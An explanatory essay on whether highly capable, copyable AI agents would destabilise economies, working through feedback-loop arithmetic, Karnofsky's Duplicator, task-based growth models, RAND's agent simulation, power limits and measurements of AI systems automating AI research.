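# Would highly capable, copyable AI agents destabilise economies and societies?

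## What the claim says and how stability is judged

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no human direction. Economists, AI researchers and writers on technology disagree about what would happen if agents matched skilled people and spread through the economy. Some argue that agents would set off self-reinforcing changes that end in runaway growth or breakdown. Others expect markets, institutions and physical limits to dampen the effects. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "unstable".

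Holden Karnofsky makes the case for runaway change in his Cold Takes blog essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which is about computer simulations of human minds. Such people, he writes, "could be instantly and accurately copied", like any software. Over the last hundred years or so, the economy has doubled every few decades. He argues that with copying it could double every year or every month until it ran into its limits. This step does not depend on the copies being conscious, so it also applies to AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) draw on the theory of the firm and write that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without bound "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". They offer this as an open question for economists. Proponents of the claim often go further and ask sceptics to describe a stable world with such agents, one without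 runaway change or breakdown.

### High capability, work without rest, copyability

The claim combines three properties, and they differ a good deal in how much they contribute.

How capable the agents are determines whether people remain a bottleneck, meaning a necessary input that is scarce and hard to replace, and so limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. If people must still do a tenth of the hours in a project and agents finish the rest instantly, the project runs at most ten times faster. The strong form of the claim therefore requires the share of work that only people can do to be close to zero.

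In November 2026, agents come close to that on some kinds of work and fall well short on others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a time horizon, which its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that in METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind this result are mostly estimates, and when models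 designed evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them good enough to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed on their own at 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March, but the rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* requires 80% success and finds that agents can do real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in their favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The first premise therefore holds best for work whose answers a machine can check, and is still a forecast for work that depends on judgment.

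An agent that never rests supplies only about four times the hours of a full-time employee, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them. This is a one-time gain. Karnofsky adds that digital people might also run faster than humans, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. Agents' lack of any dislike for work may matter more than the extra hours. Hadfield and Koh note that employers spend effort on preventing shirking, and that developers could in principle design agents that never shirk. But they also warn that nobody can be sure what goal an agent has learned to pursue, so a firm may save on preventing shirking but have to pay for checking what its agents are pursuing.

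An AI agent is copyable if, once trained, it can run as many times at once as the available compute allows. Compute means the chips and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Each human worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling, whereas a developer pays to train an agent once, however many copies it runs. To use invented figures, if training costs $1 billion and the copies work 1 billion hours in total, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour. At 100 billion hours it adds one cent, and almost all the remaining cost is for running the chips.

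The number of workers then depends on compute instead of births, and it can rise through building more data centres or reducing the compute each task needs. In OpenAI's own results, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company's November model scored higher than its September model on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If these figures hold outside the test, a budget that paid for 1,000 such tasks in September would pay for more than 3,000 in November.

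OpenAI's research staff already work with many copies at once. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked before June 2026, but for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday by mid-August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October, eleven times the level of May, with two thirds of researchers running four or more agents at once at peak times. These figures count running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure does not mean that one AI did three days of research in a day.

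Copies also share strengths and weaknesses. Hadfield and Koh observe that when a firm improves one agent, it can duplicate the improvement across all the others, which it can't do with its staff. Faults spread the same way. Correlated errors are mistakes that many agents make together because they are copies of one model or went through similar training. If 10,000 clerks each make a certain mistake on one day in a hundred, independently of one another, about 100 of them make it on any given day, and hardly ever more than 150. If 10,000 copies of one agent do the job instead, and all fail in the same circumstances, which arise on one day in a hundred, the average is still 100 errors a day. But a firm that planned for 100 errors a day would be poorly prepared, because it would have no errors on 99 days and 10,000 on the other.

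### Four meanings of "destabilise"

A forecast that agents will destabilise an economy can mean that growth will keep accelerating, with each doubling of output taking less time than the last. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which automated research causes this acceleration unless returns to research fall steeply. Fast but steady growth is different because firms and households could in principle plan and write contracts around a known rate, even though an economy that doubled every year would be very strange to live in.

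Instability can also mean that prices or wages never settle. Ordinarily a shortage raises the price, sellers bring more to market, and the price settles. If the number of available workers could double in a week, an employer who agreed a wage on Monday might find it far above the going rate by Friday, with the number of workers about to double again.

Other writers have sudden crashes or swings in mind. Hadfield and Koh point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the fall worse. An economy can have many such episodes and still show smooth annual figures.

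The hardest kind of destabilisation to observe is a slow drift in which production or government stops serving people without any visible breakdown. Hadfield and Koh describe how this could happen to prices. An agent that shops for someone knows only imperfectly what that person wants, and if enough agents buy the wrong things, prices may no longer reflect what people want at all. This cannot happen if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Mistakes may not be independent, however, when the agents are copies of a single model. The resulting prices could still be steady, so a test for turbulence alone would miss the problem.

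### Loop gain, dampers and equilibrium

Arguments that agents will destabilise something usually rely on a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a change comes back to act on itself. A firm rents compute to run agents, sells their work, and spends the takings on renting more compute. The loop gain, g, is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, per unit of the original change. Start with a shock of 1. After one trip g comes back, after two trips g², and so on, so the total is

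1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), as long as g is between 0 and 1.

At g = 0.5, the loop doubles the original shock before dying out. At g = 0.9, the total is 10 times the original shock. At g = 1, every trip adds as much as the last, so the total grows without bound. At g = 1.1, the total passes 18 times the original shock after ten trips and 1,280 times after fifty. A loop whose gain stays at or above one is a runaway dynamic, in which a small change keeps growing until some limit stops it.

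The total rises very steeply as g approaches one, which makes the matter hard to settle by measurement. Increasing g from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2, while increasing g from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the total from 10 to 20. An estimate of 0.9 with a margin of error of 0.1 covers everything from a fivefold amplification to a runaway.

A damper is anything that lowers the loop gain. Suppose one unit of compute earns the firm enough to rent 1.2 units, so that g = 1.2. Other firms notice and bid for the same chips, which raises rents by a third without anyone intending to slow growth. The same earnings now rent only 0.9 units, so the initial impulse is amplified tenfold instead of growing without limit. A legal limit or a scarce input can also lower the gain, as can a delay if part of the impulse fades or people change their minds while they wait.

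Dampers can also overshoot. If the response to a change is a change in the opposite direction, g is negative. With g = −0.5, the sequence runs 1, −0.5, 0.25 and dies away, but with g = −1.2 it runs 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and the swings widen. Slow dampers are prone to overshooting. If builders order data centres while rents are high and all take delivery two years later, they can turn a shortage into a glut. Low rents then discourage building until the next shortage.

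An equilibrium is a state, or a steady path of growth, that nobody in the system has reason to leave. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, which in the simple arithmetic above requires g to be between −1 and 1. For a growing economy, g has to describe departures from the path, not output itself. Suppose output doubles every year and a fire in some data centres leaves it 5% below its path. If the gap is 2.5% a year later and 1.25% the year after that, g is 0.5 and the path is stable, however fast output grows.

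Agents can remove an equilibrium just by making some action easy, without any dramatic feedback loop. Joel Leibo's example, in the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, is restaurant bookings. People could always have reserved tables all over town and cancelled all but one, but making the phone calls was too much bother until AI assistants could do it for them. Restaurants can tolerate one customer doing this, but if everyone does, they have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone, and behaviour settles into a new equilibrium under the changed rules. His grimmer example is a fishery that can survive fishing with nets but not with dynamite. Leibo expects such shifts to take months or a few years, because they depend on how fast people change their behaviour, and each person who changes gives others more reason to follow. The new equilibrium may be better or worse than the old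 one.

A stable state can be a very bad one. Karnofsky's essay describes "lock-in", in which the ruler of a community of digital people reprograms their environment so that any attempt to replace him either fails or resets their world to an earlier state. A disturbance there has a gain of zero, which is as stable as a society can be. Karnofsky adds that the same method could ensure that no dictator ever gains power. Proof that a world with agents would be stable would therefore not be enough to answer someone who fears the drift away from serving people.

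Judging a particular case requires knowing what the loop is, what its gain is, what dampens it, and how fast the damper acts. If nobody can trace how the effect feeds back into its cause, the case is a shock, perhaps a large one, but not a runaway. The damper's speed matters relative to the time one trip round the loop takes. At g = 0.9, a shock needs 21 trips to reach nine tenths of its final size. If each trip takes three months, as it might when firms adjust their payrolls, that is more than five years, long enough for a parliament to pass a law. If each trip takes a millisecond, as it might between trading programs, that is about a fiftieth of a second, and only dampers the exchange installed beforehand can help.

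## Growth when workers can be copied: Karnofsky's Duplicator

The argument that copyable workers would set off runaway growth starts from an old feedback loop, in which richer societies became more populous. In his 2021 blog essay *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if a machine restarted that loop. He borrows the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which a boy walks into it and two identical boys walk out. A copy starts with the original's memories and skills, so nobody has to raise or train it. Each copy costs something to make, but the number of copies is unlimited. The Duplicator is a simple stand-in for digital people and advanced AI.

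In standard growth models, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and energy sources) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People have ideas that raise productivity, higher productivity supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In Karnofsky's illustration, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it grows to eight units, and the population soon grows to eight. Each of the eight then has an idea that raises the harvest by only 50%, but together these ideas raise it from 8 units to 205.

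Models with this full loop predict accelerating growth. Karnofsky thinks the record of the last 5,000 years fits them reasonably well, though he notes that the point is open to debate. Over the last few hundred years, however, growth has been roughly steady. He attributes the change to the demographic transition, in which people who grew richer began to have fewer children. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and the loop broke. With a Duplicator, output could buy workers again. Taken literally, a return to the old pattern would make the economy infinitely large some time in the next century, so he expects a shortage of atoms, energy or something else to stop the process first. For the detailed defence of accelerating growth he refers readers to a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

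Some of the essay's examples overstate what copying could do. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run experiments she has no time for, but copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could not all be chief executive, and after a week in different meetings they would no longer know the same things. The loop needs copies that can do ordinary work and research and earn enough to pay for more copies, but they need not be copies of famous people.

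### Four years with a Duplicator

Karnofsky gives a small numerical example. A hundred people produce 100 units a year, 10 units buy one copy, and the ideas of 100 people raise productivity by 5% a year. If everyone spends all their output on copies, and the flow of ideas is in proportion to the number of people, the first four years look like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Output | Growth | Output without copying |
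|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.000 | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |
| 2 | 110.0 | 1.050 | 115.5 | 15.5% | 105.0 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.108 | 134.6 | 16.6% | 110.3 |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.175 | 158.7 | 17.8% | 115.8 |

Without copying, output grows by 5% every year. With copying, growth starts three times as fast, only because copies are cheap, and then keeps rising for two reasons. The larger population has more ideas, so productivity grows by 5%, then 5.5%, then 6.1%. Each person also produces more and can pay for more copies, so the population grows by 10%, then 10.5%, then 11.1%. The second effect alone is enough to make growth accelerate. If productivity rose by 5% a year regardless of population, output in the fourth year would be 156.2 instead of 158.7, and growth would still climb from 15.5% to 16.6%.

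The example leaves out two things that could slow growth. Ideas may become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and production may need something in fixed supply, such as land.

### The condition for acceleration

Both dampers fit into a short model. Let output be

Y = A · Pᵃ · F¹⁻ᵃ

where A is productivity, P is the number of copies, and F is the fixed input. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more copies raise output by a%. Each year a constant fraction of output goes to buying copies. Productivity grows at a rate proportional to Pˡ · A⁻ᵇ. The exponent l measures how much extra researchers speed up progress (at l = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast), and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

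Suppose a new idea raises A by 1%. Output rises by 1%, which in time pays for 1% more copies. They raise output by a further a%, which pays for a% more copies, and so on. By the same sum as for a loop with gain a, the number of copies ends up 1/(1−a)% higher. The additional research raises the growth rate of productivity by l/(1−a)%, while the greater difficulty of finding the next idea lowers it by b%. Growth therefore accelerates if

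l/(1−a) > b

and slows if the left side is smaller. If the two are exactly equal, growth is steady. Dividing the left side by the right gives the loop gain, g = l/(b(1−a)), and the condition for acceleration is that g exceeds one.

A well-known estimate of b comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom and three other economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026) take their settings from it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which correspond to l = 1 and b = 3. With these values, research effort has to grow three times as fast as productivity, and the copyable share a must exceed two thirds.

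The condition fails if the worked example keeps its starting figures but a is one half and b is 3. Output then goes from 100 to 110.1, 121.0 and 132.7, and growth falls from 10.1% to 9.9% to 9.6%. The loop still adds to growth, but its gain is two thirds, so the growth it produces fades.

Whether a real economy would cross the threshold depends on which inputs count as copyable. In a competitive economy described by this formula, an input's exponent equals its share of income, and workers receive about two thirds of American output. If agents could replace every worker and everything else were fixed, the economy would be almost exactly at the threshold. But output can also buy more buildings and machines, so they count as copyable too, which leaves only land and natural resources fixed. If these earned a tenth of all income (an invented figure), a would be 0.9 and the loop gain 3.3. If output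 could buy more of everything, a would be 1 and growth would rise even without new ideas, because each round of machines and agents could build a larger one. This is why Trammell and Korinek, in a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research, conclude that automating all production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating only research may not.

If the fixed input instead grows slowly, at n% a year, and the loop gain g is below one, output growth settles at n/(1−g)% a year. The multiplier, 1/(1−g), is the same one that amplifies a one-off shock. When the input grows at 1% a year, a loop gain of 0.5 gives 2% output growth, and a loop gain of 0.95 gives 20%.

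Neither l nor b is certain enough to extrapolate far. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell argues that research can't be divided among an unlimited number of workers. He says there is a limit to how much any number of engineers could improve an assembly line in five minutes. In the model, l would shrink as the number of copies surged. At l = 0.5, the required copyable share rises from two thirds to five sixths. But Trammell adds that much of this limit comes from how poorly human brains communicate with one another. He says larger AI systems might relax it, because one mind could hold a project that now needs a team. On b, he cites work by James Bessen and a co-author suggesting that ideas have not become harder to find, and that firms increasingly spend research money on taking business from each other. If b were 1, any copyable share above zero would be enough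 at l = 1.

### Tasks that only people can do

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap largely to bottleneck tasks, which economists call weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very fast while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

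In the model, the dispute is about whether a stays constant. The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If it is below one, every input is essential, and the copyable share shrinks as copies become plentiful.

Suppose copies do tasks that account for 90% of income, a fixed number of people do the rest, and the elasticity is one half. At the start, a is 0.9 and the loop gain is 3.3, so growth is runaway. Once there are 4.5 times as many copies, a has fallen to two thirds and the loop gain to one. With ten times as many copies, a is 0.47 and the loop gain is 0.63, so growth has become damped without any change in technology or law. If productivity has stayed the same, output has risen about fivefold by then, and even infinitely many copies could raise it only tenfold.

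Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of output. If AI did all of that work infinitely well, output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI were infinitely productive in half of all work, which amounts to a third of output, total output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The choice of elasticity matters more here than any assumption about how capable the agents are. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it concerns capital and labour as a whole, while their model uses the elasticity between individual tasks.

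These calculations keep the set of automated tasks fixed, but in practice it grows. Aghion, Jones and Jones, who applied the task approach to AI in 2019, already allowed for explosive growth if AI took over every task in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti also model how firms automate more tasks as machines improve. Better ideas lead to more automation, which in turn leads to more ideas. Their measure of how strongly progress feeds on itself corresponds to the loop gain. When they fit the model to the history of American private business, this measure is 0.95. Growth then accelerates so slowly that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be on the present trend. When they assume instead that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the measure is 2.06. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes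 infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people.

Even a loop gain of 0.95 implies, in the model, that income per person will eventually grow by 19% a year, and the true value could be above one if the measurement is slightly off. The measurement is rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum drops to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported. The paper is a preliminary version from March 2026, and some of its numbers have probably changed since. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quoted 13% growth by 2040 for the fast scenario.

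Actual growth is little help in predicting which of these futures will occur. The fast scenario begins with income growing at 4.2% a year, and American output grew by only 2.4% in 2025, so the economy as a whole is not yet following that scenario. But Jones and Tonetti also run the slow scenario in three versions: firms eventually automate everything, they never automate the last 3% of tasks, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first version and falls back to about 0.5% in the second, but all three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

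Critics of the weak-links argument mostly accept that scarce tasks limit output, but expect those tasks to be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson's 2021 report, along with a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth. Davidson has since modelled bottlenecks himself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in one field of research speeds up others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces unlimited growth within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new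 tasks fast enough. The reply to the weak-links argument depends on that condition, which is assumed in the simulation and not measured.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way automation could spread. Doing a task produces data that help to automate related tasks, and data do not wear out as machines do. If a chain of related tasks connects every task to every other, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. A task whose data nobody can collect would break the chain. Before growth explodes, a few sectors can automate quickly while human labour still dominates the wider economy.

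Trammell raises a different objection, that work may not divide into tasks the way these models assume. In the interview with Epoch AI, he describes a colleague who had to explain something to him by email and then in a video call. An AI system could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Judged by the share of her tasks that AI could do, her productivity should have doubled, but using AI would not have raised it at all. If such cases are common, the effects of AI will arrive later than task models predict and then more suddenly, once agents can do both parts of the job.

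Most economists expect the damper to hold. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts, asked to suppose extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, still predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050. This is much closer to the slow scenario than to the fast one, although the respondents, like everyone else, had no direct experience of such an economy.

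### RAND's simulation of an economy with agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) gives rough estimates for the case where nothing stays scarce. He compares two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but cannot work without them. In "Agent World", agents can fully replace people in both production and research, and buying more compute provides more agents.

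Because nobody knows how much compute the economy would buy or how many agents each unit could run, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with these and other values drawn from wide ranges. One agent does the work of one to ten people. The economy spends 0.3% to 10% of its output on compute, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. The number of agents per unit of compute varies by a factor of a thousand. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents also rises more than proportionally as compute gets cheaper.

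On average, Agent World grows by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, output is on average 3.55 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World, but a few runs with explosive growth raise this average. Median growth in Agent World is 4.6%, and an economy that grew at that rate for twenty years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. In about 2% of the runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because agents are scarce and not much better than people.

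Agent World's assumptions build in acceleration. Output can buy both agents and ordinary capital, and agents substitute perfectly for people, so there is no fixed input and no weak link. In the notation above, a is 1. Sytsma also assumes that ideas become harder to find much more slowly than Jones and Tonetti do. The report's wording makes the equation somewhat ambiguous, but b is below 1.5 on any reading. The simulation therefore can't show whether growth would run away. It is more useful for estimating how long the take-off might last if it did, and in most runs nothing dramatic happens for the first ten years. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of compute can run, but also heavily on the share of output spent on compute.

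Growth takes off in the runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and by 2045 it is at least 15 percentage points faster than in Tool World. Where agents make up less than a quarter, the gain is marginal. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. The pattern is weak evidence for this, because agents also happened to be cheap and capable in the runs with the most agent researchers, and those advantages raise growth directly.

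He describes the two worlds as extremes that bound what could happen, and assumes for Agent World that developers can keep agents safe and under control. He also leaves out unemployment, unrest and transition costs. This deliberately excludes several factors that critics expect to slow growth, so the figures are best read as the growth possible without them.

### Chips, electricity and the people who install them

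RAND's model has no explicit limit on energy, and in some runs agents outnumber people by thousands to one. Sytsma acknowledges that electricity, cooling and chip manufacturing could prevent this. He cites a 2025 estimate by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim that the world's AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. If, for illustration, each agent drew one kilowatt, that much power would run 327 million agents, slightly fewer than the US population. At 100 watts each, it would run more than 3 billion.

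If only the power supply grew, the Duplicator would be slow. A nearly fourfold increase in power over eight years is about 18% a year, which would double the number of agents roughly every four years. Efficiency gains can increase the number of agents much faster. If the energy needed for an hour of an agent's work also halved each year, the number of agents would more than double annually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains to population growth, because they add researchers and making each agent cleverer does not. In its analysis, without efficiency gains the number of automated researchers is fixed and progress cannot keep accelerating. The faster efficiency improves, therefore, the less a power limit restrains the loop.

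Ultimate limits, such as the energy or matter within reach, will eventually stop growth but may do little to slow it before then. A ceiling a thousand times above present output is about ten doublings away, which takes three centuries if the economy doubles every thirty years and a decade if it doubles every year. The inputs that matter for stability in this century are those that become scarce after the first few doublings: factory space, grid connections, land near power lines, and skilled people to do the building.

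Most of these inputs are scarce because expanding them takes time and human work, and agents might eventually do that work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about an 80% chance that feedback through chip production alone would be enough to sustain accelerating AI progress, and about a 50% chance for feedback through software alone. These are the judgments of a research group that takes explosive growth seriously, and the 80% depends on automating physical work as well as design.

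*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out how hard that work would have to be to automate for people to keep a role. If the supply of compute has an upper limit, people keep some physical jobs if automating them is possible but expensive enough. If compute grows without limit, any finite cost eventually becomes affordable, and people remain necessary only if no amount of compute can automate at least one essential physical task. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring an old building, for at least several decades. If data centres had to wait for human electricians, an economy's loop gain would be below one for that long, however many copies of its software engineers it could run.

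## AI systems that do AI research

AI agents can improve AI software on chips that are already running, without waiting for new hardware to be installed. Better AI does more AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and AI companies and outside groups have begun to measure how strong it is.

Copying matters because top researchers are scarce. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says there may be only "double digits" of people driving the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an agent as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, which can all look for further gains.

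### When software alone is enough

Let S be the number of agent researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. As in the growth model for the whole economy, l measures the effect of extra researchers and b how quickly ideas become harder to find. Since S now stands for both the research staff and the progress already made, it grows at a rate proportional to

Sˡ · S⁻ᵇ = Sˡ⁻ᵇ

Successive doublings take less time if the loop gain, l/b, is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. Suppose l = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 52%, but harder ideas then slow it by 29%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first, because 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … ≈ 15. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last and growth gradually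 slows.

These two cases would be hard to tell apart for several years. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 4.4 years with accelerating progress and 5.8 with slowing progress. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 7.5 or 13.9 years. So even slowing progress can bring large changes within a working life.

The infinite number of doublings depends on ignoring the time needed to train each new system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and argues that growth to infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If every generation took at least three months (an invented figure), each could still bring a bigger gain than the one before, so growth could be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite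 on any date.

When growth is steady, l/b equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate l/b. Each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two thirds, while the leading companies' staff and chip supply have both roughly tripled. The ratio is therefore about one, which is the threshold. Other estimates of software progress listed in the paper give different results. A tenfold gain each year would put the ratio at 2.1, and a 2.5-fold gain, one estimate for the initial training of the largest models, would put it at 0.8. Research effort is also uncertain, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and agents.

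Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas which concludes that ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI research. That only means b is above zero, which does not settle whether progress will speed up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and build on one another's results.

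### Compute for experiments

Sceptics of an "intelligence explosion", meaning extremely fast progress driven by this loop, often argue that hardware would limit it, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

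If every researcher needed a fixed amount of compute for experiments, extra copies would add nothing without more compute. If researchers and experiments can partly replace each other, extra copies still help, but the loop is weaker. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is one, and salaries make up a third of research spending, roughly their share in one estimate of the cost of training models. Doubling the number of researchers without running more experiments then raises research effort by only 26%, and a loop gain of 1.2 falls to 0.4.

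Efficiency gains can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would ease the shortage. But this helps less if researchers have to test ideas on ever larger models, and nobody has established whether they do. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer from changes in relative prices how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

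Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and others (2025) found that new algorithms had helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the company has more compute, so software progress cannot go far alone. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that worked without it. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for such algorithms.

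### How much of the research agents can do

The condition l > b assumes that agents do all the research. To test how close agents are to this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

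The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents showed poor judgment about research. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

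Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how much AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it is improving a known score, agents may already be more useful than the rejections suggest.

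Results vary even there. The Decoder reports a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. Kirgis and colleagues list another group's experiment on the same task in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline.

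Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with its own models doing the rating. Naam observes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is compatible with the 26% estimate, because even if Claude did its share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

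OpenAI's spending on agents has risen along with their running time. A chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth paying for, but neither spending nor running time measures how much research they produce.

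### How strong the loop is

Until agents do all the research, doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how much research effort a better model adds. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If l/b is one, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

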